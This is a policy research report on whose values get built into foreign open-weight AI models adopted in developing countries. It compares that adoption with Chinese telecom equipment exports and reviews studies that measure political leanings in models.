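# Whose values get embedded when developing countries adopt foreign open-weight AI models

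## What open-weight models are and who adopts them in developing countries

An open-weight AI model has trained parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Companies in China and the United States release most of the widely used ones, and developers, businesses and governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America increasingly build products on them. These products start with judgements that people abroad put into the model, on purpose or by accident, about which requests to decline, which side of a dispute to favour, and what to treat as normal in a family or a religion. Researchers and governments disagree about how much of this survives local retraining and whether adopters come to depend on their suppliers.

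The developer of Sunflower, a Ugandan language model, faced a common choice. It could pay a foreign company such as OpenAI or Anthropic for access to a closed model and send every request over the internet to that company's servers, or it could download a foreign model, train it further and run the result on machines of its own choosing. The developer built Sunflower on Qwen 3, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and used Google's Gemma for newer work, according to Munga (2026) in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa*. Paying for access is easier because the supplier maintains the machines and keeps improving the model, but the supplier also decides how far customers may adapt the model and can withdraw it.

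### Weights and the stages of training

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, cut into short pieces called tokens, and calculates a probability for every token that might come next. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers inside the function that determine those probabilities. Small models have a few hundred million of them, and the largest have more than a trillion. An adopter downloads essentially a list of these numbers, with a description of how to arrange them.

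Pretraining starts from random weights. The developer feeds in a huge corpus of web pages, books and code, and at each position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that came next. The penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right token. It is about 0.7 if the model gave that token 50%, and about 4.6 if it gave 1%. The program then adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, and repeats this an enormous number of times. The weights come to encode grammar, facts and many of the assumptions common in the corpus.

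After pretraining alone, a model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with more questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. The developer trains it on example conversations, then has people or automatic graders score its answers, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers teach most refusals at this stage.

Fine-tuning is further training that starts from existing weights, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. An adopter might use a few thousand local examples. Many adopters leave the original weights unchanged and train a small add-on file, which needs far less hardware than updating the originals. Both methods produce a derivative model.

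In distillation, a developer trains one model to reproduce another model's answers, which does not require access to the other model's weights. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several smaller models, some of them from Meta's Llama family, on answers from its own model R1. The Llama models were American but learned from a Chinese model's answers, which is one reason to be careful with national labels.

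### What the download leaves out

Closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini, stay on servers their developers control. Open-weight families include Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot's Kimi from China, and Llama, Gemma, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Nvidia's Nemotron from the United States. An open-source model in the strict sense, such as OLMo from the American institute Ai2, also comes with the training code and enough information about the training data for others to study how the developer built the model.

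Writers often confuse open-weight and open-source models. Companies routinely call open-weight models "open source", and Munga incorrectly writes that users can run an open-weight model with its full training data. Lim and Wen (2026) correctly explain in *As US ups stakes on AI, can China win over the world* that an open-weight release provides the parameters, and an open-source release adds the code and data. Developers of open-weight models usually withhold the pretraining corpus, the rules they used to filter it, the post-training examples and the instructions they gave to graders.

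Developers rarely disclose in full how they trained their open-weight models, and such disclosure is becoming rarer among the models people download. Mozilla, in *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), reviewed sixteen notable open releases and found that none gave the account of training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Longpre and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Without full disclosure, adopters can question a model and change its weights, but they cannot look up which documents or grading instructions produced a given judgement.

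### Counting adoption

This report uses "developing countries" to mean the low- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America. "Global South" covers roughly the same places but is looser and more political. ICTworks, a site about technology in aid work, cites research by Toupin and Siad, who found that most work on AI for development uses the phrase to mean Africa alone. China counts itself part of the Global South, but here it is a supplier of models. Singapore is rich, but it is relevant because AI Singapore, a government-backed programme, adapts foreign models to the languages and cultures of Southeast Asia.

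Nobody knows how many organisations in these countries run open-weight models, because whoever has the weights can run them on any suitable machine without telling anyone. Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond DeepSeek* that no central source has complete data. Researchers therefore rely on counts of downloads and derivatives from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models.

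Qwen has a comfortable lead in derivative models. Constellation Research, a technology analysis firm, quoted Hugging Face's August 2026 count of 151,448 models built on Qwen and 82,506 built on Google's models. Qwen had 2.6 times as many derivatives as all of Meta's models combined and 4.7 times as many as Llama alone. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) that Qwen's total had passed 170,000 by the end of November.

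Derivatives, though, vary widely in how much they change the original model. Some are models that a team spent months retraining on a new language. Others are quantised copies, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, without any further training. The third-largest source of derivatives, after Alibaba and Google, is Unsloth, a community account that repackages other developers' models, many of them Qwen. The total also depends on which models are counted. In March, *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reported 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 if every model with a Qwen tag is included. Alibaba's own figure in August was above 300,000.

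Downloads are a worse guide. A hospital that downloads a model once and uses it for a year adds one to the count, while a software company whose test system downloads a fresh copy after every code change may add thousands. Hugging Face acknowledges that automated systems inflate the numbers for small models. It also found that models with under one billion parameters account for 83% of all downloads where the size is known, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻 in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026). Models of that size mostly do search, tagging and document processing, rather than serving as the assistants whose views on religion or Taiwan people worry about.

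Comparisons between suppliers need the same caution. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, compared Alibaba's claim of 3 billion downloads in six months with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. Alibaba's figure comes from a company statement and the other two from Hugging Face, so the ratio means little. Estimates of national shares also vary. Meinhardt and colleagues give Chinese developers 17.1% of downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, just ahead of 15.8% for Americans, while Hugging Face's March report put the Chinese share over the past year at 41%. The periods differ, and many downloads are of models from individuals and scattered groups with no clear nationality. Chinese models have clearly gained ground on all of these measures, but the size of their lead is much less certain.

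American open-weight models remain in wide use, and some are recovering. According to 凤凰网, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Lightning had reached 2.44 million downloads by the fall, and Meta's new Muse-Glimmer-30B had reached 1.25 million. At the start of the year, *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, from Interconnects, showed that gpt-oss was doing well and that most of the newer Chinese families, including Kimi, had hardly been adopted at all. The Chinese lead came largely from Qwen, with a smaller contribution from DeepSeek. 华尔街见闻 reports that most of the open models above 100 billion parameters that American organisations released in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese models.

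These figures don't show where the users are. Hugging Face observes that models tend to be used most in the region where their developers work, so part of Qwen's total probably comes from programmers in China. The worldwide Chinese share of 41% doesn't show whether use in Nairobi is heavy or close to zero.

### What adopters give as their reasons

The better evidence on use in particular countries comes from adopters' own reports, which are patchy. The most detailed interviews are Alex Colville's for The Wire China, with developers, executives and analysts in Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore. *Closing the Adoption Gap*, a 2026 study by Kapur and Rosenberg for the American think tank New America, combines interviews, surveys and case studies to map barriers to adoption across the Global South. Kapur and Rosenberg start from scarce resources, limited state capacity and fragile institutions,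 and treat the gap between what AI can do and what it is doing as more consequential than progress at the frontier.

Adopters cite price first. Christian Guntur Lebang of Lab45, a think tank in Jakarta, told Colville that Indonesian developers consider Claude the better model but "will always pick the cheapest one". The size of the saving depends on how it is measured. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, lists at $4.40 per million output tokens, against $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, a ratio of about eleven to one. On a test of software engineering tasks, the ratio was closer to three to one. The newer GLM-5.3 cost $3.99 per task and Fable 5 cost $13.41, with nearly equal success rates of 69% and 70%. Governments are also under pressure to limit costs. In *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, Grigorian (2026) argues that public debt leaves many of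 them little room for costly AI industrial policies, and that adopting existing technology is the opportunity within reach.

An adopter who downloads the weights pays for hardware instead of tokens, and some adopters want small models while others want large ones. At half a byte per weight, a common degree of quantisation, Gemma 4's 31 billion parameters take up about 16 gigabytes, which a good desktop graphics card can hold. DeepSeek V4's 1.6 trillion parameters need about 800 gigabytes, which means a server full of data-centre chips. The Ugandan developer moved to Gemma because its smaller versions need less computing power than Qwen 3, fit on phones and can handle speech, which matters where many people do not read. Tze Jin Shee of Entermind AI, a Malaysian consultancy, wanted the biggest model he could get, and told Colville that Western developers had no open model that large to offer.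 Nvidia and the American start-up Thinking Machines have narrowed that gap in 2026 with open models of 561 billion and 952 billion parameters. Neither the Ugandan developer nor Shee chose a model for its country of origin. Munga likewise concludes that African developers are choosing what China offers and would take a competitive American product.

Executives and officials stress control as their reason for choosing open-weight models. Foong Chee Mun, who runs YTL AI Labs in Malaysia, worries that a closed system always stays in its creator's hands, whereas "open-source is something that you can control". His worry has some basis, since a brief ban in the summer of 2026 cut off overseas access to Fable 5. Locally stored weights would have kept working, and local hosting also lets an adopter keep its users' data at home. Developers in rich countries want these things too. *The AI Era Arcs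 Toward Openness*, from the Open Source Initiative, lists privacy, security and the freedom to modify among the general causes of the shift to open models. But an adopter gets these benefits only by running the model itself. Using DeepSeek through DeepSeek's own paid interface is cheap but gives the adopter very little control.

The freedom to modify a model matters most for the question of values. CSIS's *An Open Door* reports a belief among developing countries that they risk a new "digital colonialism" unless they can adapt models to their needs. Zetrix, a Malaysian company, markets an assistant called NurAI, which it describes as a collaboration with DeepSeek and as aligned with Islamic law, with input from scholars in Malaysia, Indonesia and Egypt. When Colville asked about the rights of LGBTQ people, NurAI urged them to draw closer to Allah. When asked about China's treatment of the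 Uyghurs, a Muslim minority, it gave answers in line with Beijing's justifications. It is unclear from these questions whether the answers came from DeepSeek's training or from choices at Zetrix, but they suggest that an adopter can change a model's stance on one subject while leaving a foreign government's position in place on another.

These interviews took place in Southeast Asia, and Munga writes about Africa. Adopters in Latin America may have different priorities.

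People in developing countries still use closed American models. Damar Juniarto, an Indonesian researcher who has worked with students at ten universities, found none who used Qwen or DeepSeek daily; they relied mainly on ChatGPT. *Developer Adoption Patterns Reveal AI's Uneven Global Distribution* (Waters, 2025) reports that developers in India, Indonesia and Nigeria used Claude chiefly for coding, according to Anthropic's 2025 analysis of a million conversations. Many adopters mix suppliers. Alteredverse, a Singapore start-up, prefers Anthropic's Claude Code for writing software but uses Qwen for the characters in its virtual worlds, because its engineers find that Qwen gives them more personality than Meta's open models do. Closed models can still be far ahead on demanding work. On a test of scientific tasks, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 13%.

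Governments also mix suppliers, and their ministries do not always agree. In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would use DeepSeek as a "sovereign" model and adopt AI chips from Huawei, the Chinese company whose earlier telecom networks are the usual precedent in this debate. Two days later the trade ministry said that the government had neither reviewed nor endorsed the project. Malaysia's 2026 budget names Google, Microsoft and Amazon as the main companies building its AI infrastructure and mentions no Chinese firm. Lee Chee Leong, of the University of Malaya, thinks the government wants two separate ecosystems, one led by the United States and one by China, so that it can profit from both. Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister, says the government has reason to keep quiet about the Chinese one because a signed agreement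 with Alibaba and Huawei would attract unwelcome attention in Washington.

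## What telecom equipment exports carried with them

American politicians already treat Chinese AI models as a repeat of Huawei. Seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinise the models, citing the costly removal of Huawei equipment from American networks. Congress ordered the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems within 30 days. In *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (2026), the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma thinks the comparison is half right. Whether it holds depends on what happened when poorer countries bought Chinese networks, and on whether a downloadable model is enough like a network for that history to matter.

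The equipment consists of the base stations, routers and switches that carry a country's calls and data. Huawei, the world's largest supplier, is nominally private but receives large state subsidies. Its smaller rival ZTE is partly state-owned. Since 2015 their exports have fallen under the Digital Silk Road, China's loosely defined programme of digital infrastructure and technology exports. *Countering the Digital Silk Road* (Chilukuri and Scanlon, 2025) describes the programme as "state enabled" rather than state directed, and notes that Chinese companies now rarely mention it because the association has become a liability abroad.

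The argument from telecoms to AI has four premises:

1. Poor countries took Chinese equipment because it was cheap, came with finance and left the state in control.
2. Adoption became dependency.
3. The supplier's norms came along with the equipment.
4. Open-weight models are like telecom equipment in the respects that matter.

If all four claims are true, countries that build on Chinese open-weight models should expect to depend on China and to absorb its norms. The first three are about the past, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

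### Cheap equipment, state credit and government control

Huawei bid up to 15% below its Western competitors when it entered Africa in the late 1990s, and ZTE followed with prices 30 to 40% lower, according to El Kadi (2025), in *Unpacking China's Digital Ascent in the Global South*. Both companies also offered financing, so a government that could not afford to upgrade its network could get the equipment, installation and a loan in one package, usually backed by the China Development Bank or the Export-Import Bank of China. The loans did not require privatisation or better governance, but the borrower had to spend them on Chinese contractors. Ericsson and Nokia could not match this offer, and international agreements restrict Western donors from tying their loans to contracts for their own companies.

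The pattern of sales fits this account. Carter and Carter, in *Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, examined 153 Huawei projects, worth about $1.6 billion, in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017. Populous countries, poorer countries and countries that already received Chinese aid got more from Huawei. When these factors were controlled for, autocracies were no more likely than democracies to receive a project. Costa Rica, one of Latin America's strongest democracies, was the fourth-largest recipient.

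Ethiopia is the standard example of the terms a government could get. In 2006 its state telecom monopoly agreed to buy three years of equipment from ZTE alone, under a framework deal worth $1.9 billion. ZTE borrowed from China Development Bank to lend it $1.53 billion for the purchases. The terms appear in *Government of Ethiopia secures 4.75-year maturity extension*, a record by AidData, the research group at William & Mary that tracks Chinese development finance. ZTE reportedly borrowed at 1.5 percentage points above LIBOR, then the benchmark rate for lending between banks, and lent to Ethiopia at 1 point above it, so it presumably meant to profit from the equipment.

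Sharma points out that no Western lender offered that much without asking Ethiopia to open its market. The government kept its monopoly and used the income to help finance railways and other projects, according to The EastAfrican's *Ethiopia says China's ZTE could lose part of $800m* (2014). Mobile subscribers rose from fewer than 1.2 million in September 2007 to around 17.5 million in 2012.

That growth started from very little. When Ethiopia signed its next large deal with Chinese suppliers, in 2013, about 25% of the population had a mobile phone, against an average of 70% elsewhere in Africa, and 2.5% had internet access, against 40% in neighbouring Kenya. The Economist's *Out of reach* blamed leaders who wanted the economic benefits of modern telecoms but feared what dissidents would do with them. The World Bank's private investment arm likewise traced Ethiopia's poor coverage to the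 lack of competition (IFC, 2022). So the premise is true, but "the state in control" here means that the government got the control it wanted over its own market, while Ethiopians who wanted a phone did less well.

Ethiopia is also unusual. In *The Impact of Chinese Tech Provision on Civil Liberties in Africa*, Gagliardone (2020) found that Ethiopia received $3.16 billion of the $6.77 billion that China lent African governments for communications between 2000 and 2016. Only 27 African countries received any such loans, and in most of them Chinese money paid for a self-contained project that competed with other operators' networks, so a single supplier had far less chance to shape the whole system.

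### What it cost to leave

In this report, dependency means reliance that the adopter would find prohibitively hard to end and that gives the supplier leverage. A country can find it very hard to switch suppliers without its supplier ever exploiting that, so the difficulty of switching and the supplier's leverage need separate evidence.

In Ethiopia's first deal, the World Bank found no evidence of a competitive tender, a commercial reason for giving so large a contract to one supplier, or an effective mechanism to protect Ethiopia on price. In January 2013 the operator, by then called Ethio Telecom, split the next round of work between Huawei, which got seven zones of the country, and ZTE, which got six. It signed an $800 million credit agreement with each.

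AidData's *Huawei provides $800 million, China Eximbank-backed supplier's credit* casts doubt on Sharma's view that this split restored Ethiopia's bargaining power by giving it a second Chinese vendor to set against the first. Even with Huawei in the country, ZTE refused to replace an old network in Addis Ababa unless it received another $150 million. Ethio Telecom's board ended the agreement with ZTE in April 2014 and approached Nokia and Ericsson. Nokia did not reply. Ericsson offered to take four zones for $550 million, on ten-year credit at 7.5%, when the Chinese loans of the previous year had started at roughly 2%. Ericsson lowered its rate in negotiations, but not to the level of ZTE's. ZTE then agreed to replace the old network at no extra charge, and it signed for the remaining two zones hours before Ericsson signed for its four.

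Ethiopia could therefore leave a Chinese supplier, at least partly, if it accepted more expensive credit. The threat that worked came from a Swedish company. Ethiopia still had to repay its debt, however. It has rescheduled all three loans, and the last payment on the 2006 loan now falls in June 2028, more than two decades after the equipment order. Payments on the later loans run until 2030. ZTE used its position to ask for more money, as any entrenched contractor might, but AidData records no political demand.

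The United States offers a clearer measure of switching costs because its government ordered carriers to remove Chinese equipment. Congress initially provided $1.9 billion, mainly for rural networks, but the approved costs reached $4.98 billion. The Federal Communications Commission, the telecom regulator, borrowed the remaining $3.08 billion from the Treasury in March 2025 and repaid it after a spectrum auction, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury* (2026). By June 2026 carriers had completed 53 of 126 projects, up from 13 six months earlier, and most of the rest had extensions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026).

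The American bill is strong evidence that networks are expensive to replace. It is more than 1.5 times everything Ethiopia borrowed from China for communications, yet it covers only equipment that served a small, mostly rural part of the US network. A poor state that had built its national network with Huawei or ZTE could hardly afford to replace it.

Evidence of the expense does not show that China exploited it. American officials feared that Huawei equipment would let Beijing listen in, or switch networks off in wartime. Sharma notes that there is no publicly confirmed case of anyone using a Huawei backdoor for state espionage, and concludes that the power lay in the dependency itself. That may be so, but a power that nobody has visibly used is hard to measure. The evidence supports the premise well on cost but poorly on political leverage.

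Training ties customers to a supplier more slowly. Huawei runs academies in Algerian and Egyptian universities, where students earn certificates in operating its equipment. El Kadi found that these certificates cost $100 to $500, compared with $200 to $600 for those from the American company Cisco, and that Huawei waived its fees during the COVID-19 pandemic while Cisco halved its own. Many students chose Huawei's certificates because they were cheaper. An operator whose engineers all hold Huawei certificates has a further reason to stay with Huawei. Cisco used this method before Huawei did. It had dominated the market for years, and its certificates remain the standard that Huawei is trying to displace.

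### Whether repression followed the equipment

People who claim that the supplier's norms came with the equipment usually mean surveillance and censorship, and the equipment can do both. Huawei's "Safe City" systems feed street cameras into police command centres. Its networks often include middleboxes, devices that inspect passing internet traffic and can block parts of it. Researchers have found Huawei middleboxes in 72 countries and have documented their use for censorship in at least 18. Huawei's staff sometimes helped with surveillance too. In 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ugandan police had put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician and the leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni, in 2018, and that Huawei engineers had helped them run it.

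Cases like these cannot show whether Huawei made a difference overall, since Museveni might have found another way to spy on Wine. Carter and Carter tried to estimate the difference across the world. For each country and year they took four scores from Varieties of Democracy, a project that asks experts to rate political conditions. The scores cover how often the government filters political content on the internet, how often it shuts the internet down, how thoroughly it monitors social media, and how likely it is to arrest people for political posts. Their model has this form:

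Y = βT + δX + λf + ε

Y is a country's score in a given year. T is 0 until the country receives a Huawei transfer above a chosen size, and 1 from then on. X stands for conditions that Carter and Carter could measure, such as protests, coups, elections, income and access to electricity, and δ for their effects. The letter f stands for trends across countries that nobody measures directly, and λ for how strongly a given country follows them. ε is what remains unexplained. Carter and Carter want to estimate β, the effect of the transfer.

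Nobody can observe what a recipient would have done without Huawei, so Carter and Carter estimated it using a method called generalised synthetic control. In outline, the method estimates common trends from countries that never received a transfer. It then measures how closely a recipient followed those trends over at least five years before its transfer, and projects the score the country would have had if it had carried on in the same way. The estimated effect is the actual score minus the projected one, averaged over recipients and years. Carter and Carter did this separately for autocracies and democracies.

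These estimates are for transfers of at least $1 million. The standard error in brackets measures each estimate's uncertainty, and an estimate more than about twice its standard error is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Autocracies | Democracies |
|---|---|---|
| Internet filtering | 0.40 (0.09) | 0.08 (0.05) |
| Internet shutdowns | 0.43 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.14) |
| Social media monitoring | 0.40 (0.17) | 0.20 (0.14) |
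| Arrests for online content | 0.21 (0.08) | −0.18 (0.18) |

All four kinds of repression rose in autocracies. Carter and Carter put the rise in filtering, shutdowns and monitoring at 20 to 25% of the average gap between autocracies and democracies, and the rise in arrests at about 10%. Their figure for filtering is slightly high, since the estimates for different sizes of transfer run from 0.28 to 0.48, or 13 to 22% of the 2.22 gap between the average autocracy (0.94) and the average democracy (−1.28). The effects tend to grow as governments install the equipment and learn to use it. Ten years after a transfer, shutdowns had risen by about 35% of the gap between autocracies and democracies.

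In democracies, the estimated effects point in different directions, and Carter and Carter put them at about 3% of the gap. They find no clear or consistent effect, though there may still be one. The estimate for social media monitoring is half as large as the one for autocracies, but the two are too imprecise to show a real difference. The difference is clear for filtering and shutdowns. These democracies are also far from perfect. The American organisation Freedom House rates only Costa Rica "Free" among the twenty largest recipients, according to Stanford CDDRL's *Huawei and Global Authoritarianism*. Democracies with weak courts, media and civil society were more likely to use shutdowns and monitoring after a transfer. In Zambia under President Edward Lungu, the security forces used Huawei technology to track and arrest journalists.

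Carter and Carter addressed several obvious objections. They found no similar effect for broadband, fixed telephones or internet use in general, which suggests that expanding the internet does not by itself increase digital repression. Chinese aid, weapons and other official finance had no similar effect on the scores either, which suggests that experts were not simply assuming the worst of countries where China is active. Ratings from Freedom House, which cover fewer countries and years, gave much the same result.

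Carter and Carter acknowledge that their record of transfers is incomplete. Their largest recipient is Indonesia, with $391 million, so their data cannot include the full $800 million that Huawei lent Ethio Telecom in 2013. They argue that such gaps make their estimates too low, because some recipients end up among the countries used for comparison. A harder problem to fix is that a government may buy surveillance equipment because it has just decided to crack down. Its past behaviour would not reveal that decision, and the estimated effect of Huawei's transfers would then include some repression that the government had already planned. Controlling for protests and coups reduces this bias but cannot eliminate it.

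Even taken at face value, the study supports a narrower claim than the premise makes. If Huawei's equipment carried Chinese norms, democracies that bought it should have adopted some of them too. The results look more like the spread of a capability, which governments used when they wanted to and nobody stopped them.

### How much the buyers wanted it

The view that China exports its political system along with its technology is called "digital authoritarianism". In *The Beijing Effect*, Erie and Streinz accept many of the facts behind this view but reject the explanation. They argue that there is no agreed "China model" to export, since the Chinese system grew out of a history that other countries do not share. They add that undemocratic governments differ too much for one template to suit them all, and that borrowing countries select and adapt what they receive rather than copy it whole.

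Erie and Streinz's alternative takes its name from the "Brussels Effect", the tendency of companies that must follow European Union law in Europe to follow it elsewhere too, because one set of rules is easier to manage than two. Companies have no such reason to follow Chinese data law abroad. Erie and Streinz argue that China's influence instead comes from both push and pull. The pull comes from governments that want Chinese infrastructure and choose to copy China's approach to data, above all the idea of "data sovereignty", which holds that a state may rightfully control the data that flows within and across its borders. The push comes from Chinese companies, which build the infrastructure and help set technical standards, and from Chinese diplomats, who promote data sovereignty in international bodies. In Pakistan, where Erie and Streinz conducted interviews between 2017 and 2020, they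 found data rules that, like China's, put national security above citizens' privacy.

Erie and Streinz conclude that the data sovereignty buyers want is an illusion for most developing countries. They argue that a state can govern its data only if it controls the infrastructure, and that the companies supplying the infrastructure remain, to varying degrees, under the influence of the Chinese Communist Party. They describe exposure to Chinese pressure but, as with the argument about leverage, do not document China applying it.

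El Kadi provides the closest look at how the buyers behaved. Between 2021 and 2024 she conducted 107 interviews in Algeria and Egypt with Huawei and ZTE staff, their customers and subcontractors, students, officials, and engineers at Ericsson, Nokia and Cisco. She had previously worked in Huawei's Algiers office, which helped her get access but may also have shaped her view of the company. She found that Huawei followed each host country's plans rather than trying to impose a digital blueprint. Egypt wanted to become a regional technology hub, so Huawei opened a laboratory in Cairo for developing applications with local partners. Algeria wanted fewer imports and banned foreign-made phones in 2018, so Huawei opened an assembly plant in Algiers the next year.

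Neither project transferred much technology. The Cairo laboratory left advanced research to Huawei's centres in China and richer countries. The Algiers plant assembled kits shipped from China, which Algerian authorities called "disguised import". It stopped work in January 2021, when the government also banned the kits. Algeria had enough leverage to get a factory from Huawei but not the knowledge that would have made it worth having.

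The importing governments took the initiative on surveillance. Egypt adopted a cybercrime law in 2018 that drew on Chinese practice, and has reportedly blocked hundreds of websites. In 2024 Algeria's president ordered that Huawei be given the contract for a large government data centre without an open tender, citing the need for digital sovereignty. The data was previously stored in Europe and elsewhere. A government may well buy such a data centre either to watch its citizens or to keep its records out of foreign hands, and Algeria's seems to have wanted both.

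Ethiopia also got surveillance training from the United States and spyware from European companies, which its spies could have used to collect data from a Chinese network. Gagliardone points out that the US National Security Agency began a surveillance programme with Ethiopia in 2002, years before ZTE's deal, and trained Ethiopian intelligence officers to tap online communications. Ethiopia later bought the European spyware to follow journalists and opposition leaders abroad.

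The supplier still wasn't neutral. China lent to governments and rarely to private companies or civil society, which strengthened whoever already held power. Huawei and ZTE advertised centralised control, while Chinese officials avoided recommending China's system to anyone. The most accurate version of the premise is that Chinese suppliers would sell repressive tools to almost any government that asked, and that American and European suppliers sometimes did the same.

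### How a weight file differs from a switch

The remaining premise is that models resemble telecom equipment in the respects that matter. Sharma argues that the analogy fails for the weight file itself but holds for the chips, data centres, cloud services, training and finance that turn the file into a working service. For these, she thinks it is "barely an analogy at all", because many of the same companies are selling to many of the same countries in the same way.

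Model weights differ greatly from telecom equipment. Ethiopia had to buy, ship and install every base station, whereas an adopter can copy a set of weights a thousand times for the cost of storage. A telecom network needs spare parts, software updates and often the vendor's engineers, but downloaded weights need none of these, and the vendor cannot take them back. For the same reason, Sharma notes, Washington cannot remove Chinese weights the way it removes radios. The restrictions Congress has passed apply to what government bodies buy and use.

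These differences remove much of what made telecom equipment so hard to replace. Adapting a Chinese model to run on American chips still takes days. An adopter that switches to another base model has to repeat its own retraining and testing, which can be a serious expense, but it doesn't have to replace equipment on cell towers.

Sharma's case for the buildout starts with price. Telecom equipment was expensive and sold on nearly free credit, whereas open-weight models are free to download and suppliers earn their money on the services around them. Alibaba gives Qwen away and sells cloud services to the people who use it. Huawei has opened a cloud region in Egypt, launched an Arabic language model there, and promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. Sharma also argues that adopters come to depend more on the next, better release than on the model they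 have already downloaded.

The resemblance is real, but her evidence for it consists mostly of product launches, sales pitches and training pledges. She gives no example of a Chinese state bank financing an AI system on the scale of Ethiopia's network, or of an adopter that tried to leave and could not. She calls today's dependency shallow, since a ministry can still switch by retraining on an American model next quarter. She is predicting a deeper dependency, and her argument applies to American suppliers as well. American companies hold about 70% of the world's cloud market, according to Chilukuri and Scanlon, and many African projects presented as sovereign run on American clouds.

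A switch forwards whatever people send through it, and a middlebox blocks what its operator tells it to block. A language model is more worrying in one respect, because it writes the answer itself, and its developer's training has already influenced what it includes, leaves out or refuses to discuss. This is as true of Llama and Gemma as of Qwen and DeepSeek. The buyer can change a model far more thoroughly than it could change ZTE's equipment, but if it changes nothing, it gets the developer's choices.

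The telecom record is therefore a poor guide to the argument about values. In that record, governments used foreign tools for their own purposes, and courts, journalists and civil groups sometimes stopped them. Someone in Kampala had to decide to spy on Bobi Wine, and a court could in principle have ruled against that decision. But a student in Kampala can get one side's version of a territorial dispute from a model trained abroad without anyone in Uganda having decided anything, and it is much less clear whom a court or a newspaper would hold responsible.

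## What it means for a model to have values, and where they sit

One slanted answer to that student may be a fluke, because chatbots usually pick each word partly at random and can answer the same question differently each time. An embedded value is a stable tendency in a model's answers to favour some moral, cultural or political judgements over others, whether or not anyone intended it. This definition covers only a pattern across many answers and does not require the model to believe anything.

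Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, show how to measure such a pattern. They take a question that calls for judgement, such as whether a country should stop immigration, and collect five answers from the model. A second model, GPT-4o, estimates how likely it is that each answer supports the topic, opposes it or stays neutral. The model's value on topic T is the average of these estimates:

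v(T) = (1/N) × Σ (p_support, p_neutral, p_oppose)

N is the number of answers, which is 250 because Bhatia and colleagues ask 50 questions on each topic. A model that scores 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on immigration clearly leans in favour of it, even if a few of its answers oppose it. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's ratings and agreed with 92% of them.

### Things that look like values

A single survey answer can mislead a researcher, as happened in the pilot for Ko's *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026). Ju-Chun Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, asked Bolt, an open-weight model from the American company Nvidia, once, in Chinese, whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China. Bolt answered no. A copy edited to stop refusing requests answered yes, and Ko suspected that the edit had exposed a hidden pro-Beijing slant. He then measured the probability of a "yes" answer, which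 was 42% for the original and 60% for the edited copy, so both were close to undecided. On two similar questions, the probability was below 10% for both.

The values a model expresses also depend on the length of its answer. *Do Language Models Think Consistently?* (2025) compared the values in models' short and long answers and found a very weak correlation between them in models that had only been pretrained.

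Researchers therefore ask each question many times and in many ways. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) took 239 statements from European voting guides, wrote six versions of each, combined them with twelve sets of instructions and sampled every combination 30 times, for a total of 2,160 answers per statement. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and concluded that single answers vary around a stable centre. Part of their evidence for the variation is weak because it comes from asking two models to match emojis to tweets. Their evidence for the stable centre is better, since about half of the 21 models they examined most closely varied less in their answers than the people of any one country do.

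A model's values are also different from its developer's stated intentions. Some philosophers of technology say that an object embodies a value only if its designers meant it to. That definition fits a sea dike, which engineers build to keep people safe, but it would exclude most of what a model absorbs from the web. Nvidia states that it tested Bolt for unwanted bias only in English. It presumably had no plan for how Bolt should answer questions about Taiwan in Chinese, but some of Bolt's answers to them lean heavily to one side.

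Evidence can settle a factual error, whereas a value involves a judgement. A model that gives the wrong date for Taiwan's National Day has made a factual error. If its mistakes help the same government across many questions, they are also evidence of an embedded value. Ko found that a Qwen model was about as likely to accept that the Chinese army fired on civilians in 1989 as that it did not (57% against 58% in one test). The same model was almost always right about the status of Japan, New Zealand and South Korea, so it was not just bad at judging statements.

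### Where values enter

A model gets its first leanings from its pretraining text and stores them in its weights, so anyone who downloads the model gets them too. Ceron and colleagues could study the effect of pretraining text only in models whose developers publish their training data, and chose OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every pretraining dataset, by between 1.66 and 2.55 to one. Falcon comes from a state-backed institute in Abu Dhabi, but its text came from the English-language web and leaned left by more than two to one. Across eight policy issues, the stances in the documents correlated with those in the models at 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the models already showed this pattern before any post-training. Eight issues are few, and a correlation cannot prove that the documents caused the stances, but it is hard to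 see where else a model with no post-training would have got them.

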